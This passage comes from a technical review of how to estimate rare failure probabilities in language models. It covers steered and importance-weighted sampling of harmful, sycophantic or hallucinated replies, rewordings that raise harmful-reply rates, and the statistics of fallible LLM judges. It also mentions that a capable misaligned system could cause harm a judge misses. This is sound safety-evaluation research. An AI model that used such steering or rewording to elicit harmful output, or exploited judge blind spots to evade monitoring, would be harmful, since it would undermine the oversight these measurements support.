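| Token " meio", Gemma-2, 10 tokens | $1.08 \times 10^{-9}$ | about 0.001 expected | 1.3% |

On Gemma-2, the profanity event is about 58,000 times as common as the token, but its reference probability has 13 times the error. The token's reference probability used twice as many rollouts, which explains only a small part of the difference in error.

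An error of 15% to 18% is small enough for judging whether estimates are within a factor of ten. By that standard, the trained proposal needed 64 samples on GPT-2 Small and 384 on Gemma-2, while naive Monte Carlo needed 34,858 and 47,311. The trained proposal needed fewer samples in 44 of the 47 cases that Yang and colleagues compared. With training time included, however, naive Monte Carlo would be slightly faster on both models, as it is for tokens of similar probability on GPT-2 Small. The trained proposal would save time on rarer profanity events, but checking its estimates there would require far more rollouts. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, a reference with the same 17.7% error would need about 32 billion rollouts.

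### Why structure matters more than rarity

The profanity event would be much easier to verify if it were changed slightly, so that it occurs when the text contains at least one word from a fixed list and each listed word is a single token. The first-hit shortcut would then work as it does for one token, using the sum of the listed words' next-token probabilities at each position.

The weighted sum doesn't allow this, because whether a token takes the text over the cutoff depends on the total so far, and a later token with a negative weight can bring the total back below it. A researcher could still avoid sampling the last token by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that would leave the final score above the cutoff. But the other tokens would still have to be sampled, and in most texts they would leave the score too low for any last token to make a difference. Liu and colleagues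 use a learned score for toxicity in stories, which can take context into account, unlike a word count, but has even less structure to exploit.

The shortcut could also improve the third of Jones and colleagues' stand-ins. They sampled whole answers because the keyword could occur anywhere, and they gave a probability of zero to any query whose 100 answers never contained it. If the keyword, such as "bleach", is a single token, its presence in an answer is the kind of event that Yang and colleagues later measured. Someone with access to the next-token probabilities could add up the keyword's probabilities along the same 100 answers and get a nonzero estimate for every query, with almost no extra computation.

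The estimates might still be badly wrong for a model trained to refuse, because the shortcut misses contexts that no sampled answer reaches. If only one answer in 10,000 begins to comply, 100 sampled answers have a 99% chance of all being refusals, in which the keyword may be far less likely. A keyword in dangerous instructions probably becomes likely only after the model begins to comply, so its probability would be hard to verify even though a single token defines the event.

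## Experiments on failures judged by a language model

A keyword test can flag a harmless refusal and miss dangerous instructions that use other words. A language model that reads the whole reply can avoid both mistakes. The judge in the StrongREJECT benchmark, for example, is prompted to act as a malicious user and grade how much the reply would help. A refusal should get the lowest grade even if it mentions bleach, and useful instructions should still count even if they include a legal warning. The same approach works for failures with no telltale words, such as flattery and invented facts. It can be applied to ordinary assistant models, and it aims to directly measure the failure a developer cares about, without a stand-in sentence or a word list.

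Angell and colleagues used this judge, a version of Google's small Gemma-2B model fine-tuned for grading. It scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. One reply that scored 0.75 answered a request for help with a fake passport by first noting that this was illegal and then listing general steps "for educational purposes".

### Ten thousand replies to each request

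The 313 StrongREJECT requests contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's training). The table shows, for each of the five models, the share of requests that led to a harmful reply.

| Model | Harmful when always choosing the likeliest token | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 | No harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
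| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

In the first column, 1.6% is five requests and 0.3% is one, so a conventional test would have made four of the five models look almost perfectly safe. Repeated sampling also changed the models' order. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once each request had about 1,000 samples.

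The middle column depends on the number of samples. A request has an even chance of entering it if the probability that the judge labels a reply harmful is about $7 \times 10^{-5}$, so the figure for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that roughly three-quarters of the requests have a probability around that level or higher. This probability includes the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the column even if no reply were harmful.

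### A steered model as the proposal

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw replies from a steered copy of the model that refuses less often. They keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and by switching back to the original model after a set number of tokens.

Together, these limit how large an importance weight can become. If the original model has a share $\alpha$ in the mixture, the proposal gives every token at least $\alpha$ times its original probability, and one token can multiply the weight by at most $1/\alpha$. Tokens after the handover leave the weight unchanged. With a handover after $t$ tokens,

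$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \le \alpha^{-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the handover comes after 10 tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024. If it comes after 100 tokens, the limit is about $10^{30}$, which is too high to be useful. An early handover can work for harmful requests because the first few words of a reply probably determine whether the model refuses, and a reply that has begun to comply tends to continue.

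The researchers chose the steering strength, the mixture and the handover point using trial samples for a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for every request. This spreads the work of building the proposal over many estimates, whereas Yang and colleagues trained a new proposal for each event. However, one proposal may suit some requests much better than others.

Estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that steering reduced the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They also found nonzero probabilities for more requests with 500 steered replies than with 1,000 ordinary ones.

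A repeat of the experiment for sycophancy and hallucination used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an invented animal, and a reply that supplied a Latin name and a habitat counted as hallucination. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A reply counted as a failure if it scored at least 50 on both. The coherence threshold was needed because strong steering can produce garbled text. At every sample size, the steered proposal was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

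Some of these labels are debatable. When a user called nine-to-five schedules outdated and asked for agreement, a reply that opened by saying many people shared this opinion counted as sycophantic. Another judge might have called it polite. Changing the judge's instructions could considerably change the event's probability even if the model stayed the same.

### What the references can confirm

The last column of the table shows the share of requests that Angell and colleagues left out of their comparison because the reference was zero. This kind of reference can verify less of a model's behaviour when the model is safer. They could check the estimates for nearly every request with Llama-3.2-1B, but for fewer than one in five with Olmo-3-7B, the model that looked safest.

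For the remaining requests, the check is better when there are more harmful replies. With ten harmful replies in 10,000, the plausible probabilities span a fourfold range, whereas with a hundred they range from 0.0081 to 0.0122. The references are therefore good evidence that the method works for probabilities of about $10^{-3}$ and above. The claim that 500 samples can estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$ has weaker support, because the reference for such a request is typically based on one harmful reply.

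Before comparing the estimates, the researchers also raised any value below $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$. An estimate of zero for a request with a reference of $10^{-4}$ then counts as 100 times too low instead of infinitely too low. At that probability, 500 ordinary replies contain no harmful one 95% of the time, so the measured error of naive Monte Carlo depends mainly on the floor. The size of the steered method's advantage on the rarest requests therefore also depends partly on the floor. A floor of $10^{-5}$ would have halved the error of a zero estimate on a logarithmic scale, and a floor of $10^{-4}$ would have reduced it to zero.

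Another check compared several steering strengths by their mean squared error against the references, and the chosen settings had the lowest error on all the models. But errors in estimating rare failures barely affect this measure. Estimating 5% when the truth is 10% adds 0.0025 to the squared error, while estimating $10^{-3}$ when the truth is $10^{-4}$ adds less than a millionth. The result shows that the selection procedure works for requests that often succeed.

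The paper nevertheless reports much smaller probabilities, down to $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. With 500 samples, the weights of all the harmful replies in the sample would add up to only $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Phi-4 itself would therefore almost never write the harmful replies that the steered model produced. There may be other harmful replies to the request that Phi-4 is more likely to write but that the steered model did not produce.

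Such an estimate is more useful for setting a lower limit on the true probability than an upper one. An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative exceeds ten times the true value at most 10% of the time, so a true probability below $5 \times 10^{-13}$ would be surprising. No similar rule gives an upper limit. If 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harmful one, they would rule out only probabilities above about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is almost nine orders of magnitude higher than the lower limit.

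Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a judge would miss. Their method also needs access to a model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They explain that they had to choose prompts with a substantial chance of failure because ordinary sampling would otherwise have given them nothing to compare against. A typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing sycophancy or hallucination, so their tests left out the low-risk conversations that make up most ordinary use.

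### How much rewording changes the probability

The smallest estimates come from an experiment on paraphrases. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biological threats, which left 309. The table shows two requests that the researchers picked at random, one about making somebody feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The last column gives the smallest increase that counting could establish if the estimate for the rewording were correct and none of 10,000 replies to the original wording were harmful.

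| Request and model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording | Estimated increase | Increase that counting could establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 300 million-fold | 5-fold |
| Gender, Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 10,000-fold | 5-fold |
| Gender, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | undefined | 470-fold |
| Xenophobia, Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 | 200,000-fold | 630-fold |
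| Xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 | 2 million-fold | 930-fold |
| Xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 | 2,250-fold | 1,500-fold |

Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but the effect was also large in a separate test with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

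Rewording can thus turn a rare failure into a common one, and this conclusion does not depend on the tiny estimates. This sensitivity to wording also makes references harder to reuse, because a probability measured for one wording may be wrong by a factor of hundreds for another. Giving each of the 7,725 paraphrases its own 10,000-reply reference would take 77 million judged replies per model.

### Using a graded score to guide the search

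A steered proposal needs a direction that makes the failure more likely. An alternative is to sample many replies in parallel and favour those whose beginnings seem likely to lead to the failure. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does this with twist functions, which are learned functions that summarise what a beginning implies about the finished text.

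Learning such a function is difficult if the event never occurs in the training samples. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) addresses this problem. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method trains the twist functions on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. Suppose that one text in ten scores above 1, one in ten of those scores above 3, and one in ten of those scores above 5. A score above 5 has a probability of only 0.001, but at each stage of training, one in ten samples scores above the next threshold.

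The method requires a score with useful intermediate values. Xun and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because they supply only yes-or-no labels. They argue that most failures have no intermediate signal, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. A judge can return grades, but if every refusal gets the lowest grade, the grades don't show which refusals came closest to failing.

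In October, the Tulane group followed this with Weighted Ensemble sampling, the method of Liu and colleagues that copies and drops unfinished outputs and needs no trained twist functions. Suppose four unfinished stories each have a weight of 0.25, and only one looks promising. The program puts that story in one group and the other three in another, then gives each group two places. The promising story becomes two copies with weights of 0.125, and two stories drawn from the other group carry weights of 0.375. The base model continues all four independently. Each copy that ends in the event adds 0.125 to the estimate. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is useless.

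A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues grouped partial responses by the model's internal activations early on and by the judge's score later, because a score for the first few words mostly reflects what the model has already written, not what it will write next.

### Toxic stories

Their first test used TinyStories-33M, a model with about 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The model generated 20 tokens after each of four openings. The event was a score above a cutoff on ToxiGuardrail, a learned toxicity classifier. To get the reference probabilities, they counted how often the event occurred in 1,048,576 ordinary samples per opening.

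| Opening | Cutoff | Reference probability | Occurrences | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Once upon a time, there was a" | 7 | $2.19 \times 10^{-5}$ | 23 | 21% |
| A girl finds an old cabinet | 3 | $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13 | 28% |
| A rhinoceros lives in a forest | 5 | $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$ | 46 | 15% |
| Ben and Tom are friends | 3 | $9.06 \times 10^{-5}$ | 95 | 10% |

These events are rarer than any that Angell and colleagues could check, but are less clearly failures. The paper illustrates the first one with a story about a stubborn donkey who wants to put his head out of a hole in the wall. ToxiGuardrail gave the story a score of 8.28, well above the cutoff.

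Liu and colleagues gave each method 14,336 samples per run and reported how far its average over 40 runs was from the reference. For the cabinet story, the best version of Weighted Ensemble was off by 1.0%, twisted sequential Monte Carlo by 10.5% and the steered method by 34.7%. The data are too noisy to support such fine distinctions. The best version's individual runs had a standard deviation 1.65 times their average, so the average was uncertain by more than a quarter, and the reference had an error of 28%. A difference of 40% would have been unremarkable, and the agreement to within 1.0% was largely luck. Liu and colleagues had also tried 32 combinations of activations and switching point on this story, with errors from 1.0% to 467.5%, and the three they included in the main comparison were all within 5% of the reference.

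The spread between runs is more informative. By the paper's measure, which compares variances, two of the three highlighted versions needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the third needed about the same number. Applying the same formula to the published spreads of the other two methods suggests they were less efficient than ordinary sampling.

The practical benefit, however, is larger than the variance suggests. With the same budget, ordinary sampling would return zero in about 84% of runs. The three versions of Weighted Ensemble returned zero in 3% to 9% of runs, and the other two methods in 11% to 13%. A user who can do only one run would usually learn more from any of these five methods than from ordinary sampling.

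Producing more toxic stories did not always improve the estimate. When Liu and colleagues grouped by the toxicity score from the start, 97% of the final stories passed the cutoff, but the method was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping first by activations produced fewer toxic stories but a more precise estimate.

### Harmful requests with a smaller budget

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on StrongREJECT requests, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They again used the StrongREJECT judge, but with cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.85 depending on the request, so some of their events include partial help that Angell and colleagues would not have counted. They estimated each reference probability from 10,000 replies of up to 256 tokens and gave each method 1,024 samples per run. They describe the references as large-sample estimates, not exact values.

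The table shows three of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The ± figures are spreads over five runs, and the last column gives the spread to expect from 1,024 ordinary replies.

| Category of request | Reference | Weighted Ensemble | Steered method | Spread of ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 1.79 ± 0.63% | 0.50% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | 0.60% |
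| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 0.57 ± 0.13% | 0.16% |

Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference in all three cases, and the paper reports the same ranking for the other categories and for Qwen2.5-7B. But the comparison omits ordinary sampling with the same budget. Ordinary sampling should have done about as well or slightly better on the first two requests, because these events are common enough to sample directly, occurring in roughly one reply in 26 to 39. Only the results for the third request suggest an advantage, and that evidence rests on five runs and a reference with 25 harmful replies.

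The steered method's poor results are also weak evidence about how well steering can work. Liu and colleagues used the original code with its default settings, but used 768 of the 1,024 samples to choose the proposal and 256 for the estimate. The resulting proposals did little to make harmful replies more likely. They produced harmful replies 2.34% of the time for the disinformation request and 1.88% for the harassment request, both below the model's ordinary rates. For illegal goods, the rate was 0.39%, or one harmful reply per run. Angell and colleagues used about four times as many replies for each estimate and chose one proposal using many requests.

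### Changing the cutoff after sampling

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. For the rhinoceros story, Liu and colleagues ran each method with a cutoff of 5, then reused the samples for a cutoff of 3. This change raised the reference probability from $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$.

One version of Weighted Ensemble estimated $2.85 \times 10^{-4}$ for the new, wider event. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave $1.13 \times 10^{-4}$ and the steered method $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$, both less than half the reference. The reference is based on about 303 occurrences and has an error of 6%, so noise in the reference cannot explain the gap.

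Both proposals favoured stories that scored above 5 and undersampled those between 3 and 5. Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal proposal for the narrower event would never produce the stories that the wider event adds, which would bias the reused estimate. Real proposals can usually produce a few of these stories, but the estimate then tends to be too low, as it was for Yang and colleagues' widened token events.

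### Why a judged reference costs so much

The first-hit shortcut for tokens has a counterpart for judged events. Let $\psi(y_1,\dots,y_t)$ be the probability that a reply beginning with these $t$ tokens will end up as a failure. Then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(y_1,\dots,y_t)\right]$$

The average over beginnings gives the exact answer and would usually need far fewer samples than counting. But the model does not output $\psi$, though it does output the next-token probabilities that the token shortcut uses. Twist functions and the groups in Weighted Ensemble are meant to approximate $\psi$ well enough to guide sampling. Using such an approximation as the reference would build its errors into the test.

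Avoiding the random draw of the last token is a limited option for the profanity score, but here it would take a lot of computation. A program would have to run the judge on every possible last token, which means tens of thousands of judgements for a single reply.

A judged reference therefore requires complete replies and a judgement of each one. The experiment on harmful requests used 15.65 million judged replies, but only 10,000 for any one combination of model and request. The references for sycophancy and hallucination used 800,000 more. Each of these replies was scored separately for the trait and for coherence, which required 1.6 million judgements by a model of about 120 billion parameters. For a failure with probability $10^{-6}$, a reference with a 10% error would require 100 million judged replies for a single wording of one request.

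Sample counts can leave out some of the judge's computation. With the settings that Liu and colleagues list for harmful requests, Weighted Ensemble pauses every 16 tokens and, after token 96, groups replies by the judge's score. The judge scores unfinished replies in nine rounds and finished replies in one, for about 10,240 judgements per run. The method generates less text than the 10,000-reply reference but calls the judge about as often.

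Xun and colleagues used text patterns instead of a judge to detect seven behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. A program can match these patterns with very little computation. They generated 50 million replies of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 real user prompts, using Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters. They checked every reply for all seven behaviours. A judge labelling 100 replies a second would take nearly four months to label these billion replies for just one behaviour.

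| Event | Label | Replies per prompt | Rarest nonzero reference | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | Fine-tuned judge | 10,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| Toxic story | Learned classifier | 1,048,576 | $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13 |
| Text pattern | Pattern matching | 50,000,000 | about $10^{-5}$ | at least 500 |

The 500 occurrences in the last row are the minimum that Xun and colleagues required, which keeps the relative standard error below 5%. They also provide enough real examples to test a proposal's coverage directly. For each of 21 tasks, the researchers set aside 250 of the original model's replies that showed the behaviour, then calculated how likely each was under the proposal. A real failure with very little probability under the proposal indicates a gap in coverage that the proposal's own samples cannot reveal.

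By this test, no method both used little compute and accurately reproduced the original model's failures. Steering and prompting used little compute, but they stopped improving while still far from the true distribution. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving, but needed about a million model runs to match the other two methods. Where steering fell short, the behaviour mattered more than its rarity, so a steered proposal that works for harmful requests may not work for a different failure with the same probability.

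## The arithmetic of autorater errors when failures are rare

An autorater's mistakes matter when it replaces a human judgement of harm, but not when its verdict defines the event. Angell and colleagues used one judge for both steered sampling and counting, so their comparison is a fair test of the sampling method, and the only difficulty is labelling enough replies for a reference probability. But if a developer reads the same result as the probability of a harmful reply, the judge's mistakes affect the estimate.

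### The observed failure rate

Let $\mu$ be the prevalence, the true share of replies that are failures. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures that it flags, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags. The share of all replies that the judge flags is

$$m = s\mu + f(1-\mu)$$

Suppose the prevalence is $10^{-5}$, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the false positive rate is $10^{-3}$. Ten million replies then contain 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless replies. The observed rate is 0.001009, about 100 times the true one, and only 0.9% of the flagged replies are real failures.

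The same judge would be quite adequate for a common failure:

| True prevalence | Observed rate | Observed ÷ true | Share of flagged replies that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.91 | 99% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 47% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.101% | 101 | 0.9% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.100% | 10,000 | 0.009% |

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula for Pinterest's daily estimates of how many views go to content that breaks its rules. They point out that missed failures can lower the estimate by at most the share missed, here 10%, whereas false positives raise it by a factor of about $f/\mu$, which grows without limit as failures become rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

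The observed rate is also a poor measure of progress. If further training eliminated the failure, the rate in the example would fall from 0.001009 to 0.001000. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 100 million judged replies from each version of the model. A change in writing style that made the judge 1% less prone to false positives would lower the rate by about as much.

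### Importance sampling reproduces the judge's errors

Importance sampling doesn't remove these errors, because the weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the base model but not for wrong labels. The estimate therefore converges to $m$ instead of $\mu$. The judged event also includes harmless replies that the judge flags, and a proposal designed to produce harm may seldom produce them.

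Suppose half of a proposal's replies are harmful and the harmless ones keep their relative frequencies. With the same judge, the probabilities are as follows.

| Reply | Base model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.45 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Harmful but missed | $10^{-6}$ | 0.05 | contributes nothing |
| Harmless but flagged | $10^{-3}$ | 0.0005 | 2 |
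| Harmless and not flagged | 0.999 | 0.4995 | contributes nothing |

In 1,000 samples, about 450 harmful replies contribute a total of $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to the estimate. A single false positive adds $2/1{,}000 = 0.002$, which is 200 times the true probability of harm. About 61% of runs of this size contain no false positive and give an estimate close to the truth, while the other 39% give one at least 200 times too high. With 10,000 samples, over 99% of runs contain a false positive, and the estimates cluster around 0.001. Drawing more samples therefore moves the typical estimate away from the probability of harm and towards the judge's observed rate.

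The remedy takes little work in this case, because a person can find the false positives by reading the few flagged replies with the largest weights. Pinterest does something similar. Its system samples risky-looking content more often and corrects for this with weights, so a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's figure. Dobi and colleagues flag such days automatically, and when the figure triggers an alert, policy experts review the most influential items before anyone accepts the change as real.

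The judge's error rates may also differ on a proposal's replies, because steering can produce rambling or half-compliant text that is harder to grade than an ordinary refusal. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless steered replies but only 0.1% of the base model's. Subtracting 5% from the base model's observed flag rate of 0.1% would give a negative probability.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the text. It scores a judge by sensitivity minus false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. These were judgements of correctness, not harm, but there is no obvious reason why judgements of harm should be more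 stable. Dobi and colleagues deal with the problem by drawing their human-checked items from the same weighted sample they use for the final estimate and applying the same weights, which gives the error rates that apply to that estimate.

### Subtracting the false positives

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the formula for $\mu$ gives the true prevalence:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\hat{m} - \hat{f}}{\hat{s} - \hat{f}}$$

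This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. If $\hat{m}$ comes from $N$ judged replies, $\hat{f}$ from $n_0$ replies that people have labelled harmless, and $\hat{s}$ from $n_1$ that they have labelled failures, the variance is approximately

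$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{N} + (1-\mu)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + \mu^2\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

Labeling more replies with the autorater can make the first term as small as desired. The third term is tiny when failures are rare, because it contains $\mu^2$. That leaves the middle term, which depends on how many harmless replies people have checked.

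With 10,000 checked harmless replies, the judge in the example would make ten false positives on average. Even if the observed rate and the sensitivity were known exactly, the corrected estimate would be right only if the judge made exactly ten false positives, which has a 13% chance. With nine or fewer, the estimate would be at least 12 times too high, and with 11 or more (a 42% chance) it would be negative. A relative standard error of 10% would require about 1.2 billion checked harmless replies. People could reach the same precision by labelling ten million random replies without a judge.

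A better judge reduces the number of checks, but someone has to show that it is better. If a judge makes no errors on $n$ harmless replies, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. Establishing a rate below $10^{-6}$ therefore takes about three million checked replies without an error. At 30 seconds each, that is 25,000 hours of reading. The human labels would also have to be almost perfect. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, the majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate was at least 1.9%. Such test sets may contain more borderline items than ordinary traffic does, but 1.9% is 19,000 times one in a million.

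*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The study used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a labelled set, so the study's correction returns zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of pairs. With only 94 pairs, the judge's actual false positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%.

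Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a condition for when a corrected judge outperforms human labels alone at certifying that a failure rate is below a threshold. For a rare failure with a true rate close to the threshold, the condition reduces to approximately

$$f < s(2s-1)\,\mu$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a prevalence of $10^{-5}$, the false positive rate must be below about $7 \times 10^{-6}$, which means at least 56% of the flagged replies must be real failures. Lee and colleagues get the same limit by comparing the variances of the two approaches. Feng and colleagues used a threshold of 25% in their main simulation, and they warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

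Comparing two models is also risky. Suppose both fail once in 100,000 replies, but the judge's false positive rate is 0.0010 on one model's replies and 0.0011 on the other's. A correction that uses the first rate for both will make the second model appear to fail about 12 times as often. Fiedler found that sharing error rates in this way could even reverse the result of a comparison and make the wrong result look highly certain.

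### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random sample of $n$ replies that the judge has also labelled, and the average difference between the two sets of labels gives a correction to the judge's rate on a much larger set:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{PPI}} = \hat{m} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(J_j - H_j)$$

Here $J_j$ is the judge's label for reply $j$ and $H_j$ is the human label, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but it can be very noisy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives its variance. In the running example, with unlimited judging, the variance is about $10^{-3}/n$, which is 100 times the $10^{-5}/n$ from the same human labels without a judge.

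A later version, PPI++, adds a coefficient $\lambda$ that controls how much the judge contributes:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{H} + \lambda(\hat{m} - \bar{J})$$

$\bar{H}$ and $\bar{J}$ are the average human and judge labels in the checked sample. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.009, almost the same as the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and it lowers the variance by only 0.8% compared with human labels alone. But $\lambda$ also has to be estimated, and a random sample of 10,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The estimate is then zero, however informative the judge is.

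Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, PPI++ with the best coefficient is as precise as an estimator designed to reach the theoretical minimum variance. The poor result therefore comes from the limits of random checking with this judge, and a better formula for combining the labels would not help much.

People also can't simply add more failures to the checked sample. If half of the sample were failures, ordinary PPI would return about 5% in this example, because the correction assumes that the sample has the same mix of replies as the larger set. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen allows for a different mix, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. But the harmless replies in a specially assembled set are often the difficult ones, so the judge's false positive rate on them may be much higher than usual.

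Another approach sets limits on the judge's error rates in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many judge labels and uses constrained maximum likelihood to find the failure rate that best fits the data within such limits. For a rare failure, the limits must be extremely tight. If the false positive rate is known only to be below 0.2%, an observed failure rate of 0.1% is compatible with a true rate of zero.

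### Checking flagged and unflagged replies separately

Random checking wastes nearly all the human labels on replies that the judge correctly left unflagged. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI assumes a fixed sampling scheme, though newer versions let earlier results guide which items people label. For rare failures, a simple stratified design already helps a great deal. People check a random sample of the flagged replies and a separate random sample of the unflagged ones. If the shares of real failures are $a$ and $b$, then

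$$\mu = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

An unflagged reply cannot be a false positive, so people can measure false positives by reading only flagged replies. In the example, they would need to read about 11,000 flagged replies to find roughly 100 real failures, which gives the rate of caught failures with a 10% error. Random checking would take about 1,000 times as much reading.

Measuring the missed failures requires people to read many more replies. In the example, one unflagged reply in a million is a failure. If people read 10,000 unflagged replies and found no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed failures would be $3 \times 10^{-4}$, or 30 times the true total failure rate. To lower the limit to $10^{-5}$, they would have to read 300,000 replies and find no failures.

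The table compares the human labels needed for a 10% relative standard error in the running example, assuming that judging by machine is free.

| Method | Human labels | Replies that people read |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10 million | Random |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.2 billion | Nearly all harmless |
| PPI | 1 billion | Random |
| PPI++ | 9.9 million | Random |
| Separate samples, total failure rate | 1.2 million | 9% flagged, 91% unflagged |
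| Flagged replies only, caught failures | 11,000 | Flagged |

The last row is for a narrower question than the others. The row above it gives the best split for the total rate. That split assigns about 1.1 million labels to unflagged replies and finds about one missed failure on average.

A good proposal can reduce these numbers much further. If half of its replies are harmful and it covers the different kinds of harm in the right proportions, people could label 1,000 of its replies and get a relative standard error of about 3%, with hardly any need for the judge. The result would still depend on coverage, and the database example showed that we can't confirm coverage from the samples themselves.

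### Several judges with the same blind spots

Requiring two judges to agree would eliminate nearly all false positives if their errors were independent. If each wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, both would flag only one in a million. With a sensitivity of 0.9 each, together they would catch 81% of failures. If one reply in 100,000 is a failure, 89% of the replies flagged by both would be real failures.

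Errors are seldom independent. If the errors of two judges on harmless replies have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both flag the same harmless reply is

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

For small $f$, this is close to $\rho f$. With a correlation of 0.2, it is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and only about 4% of the replies flagged by both judges are real failures. The second judge reduces the false positives by a factor of five instead of 1,000.

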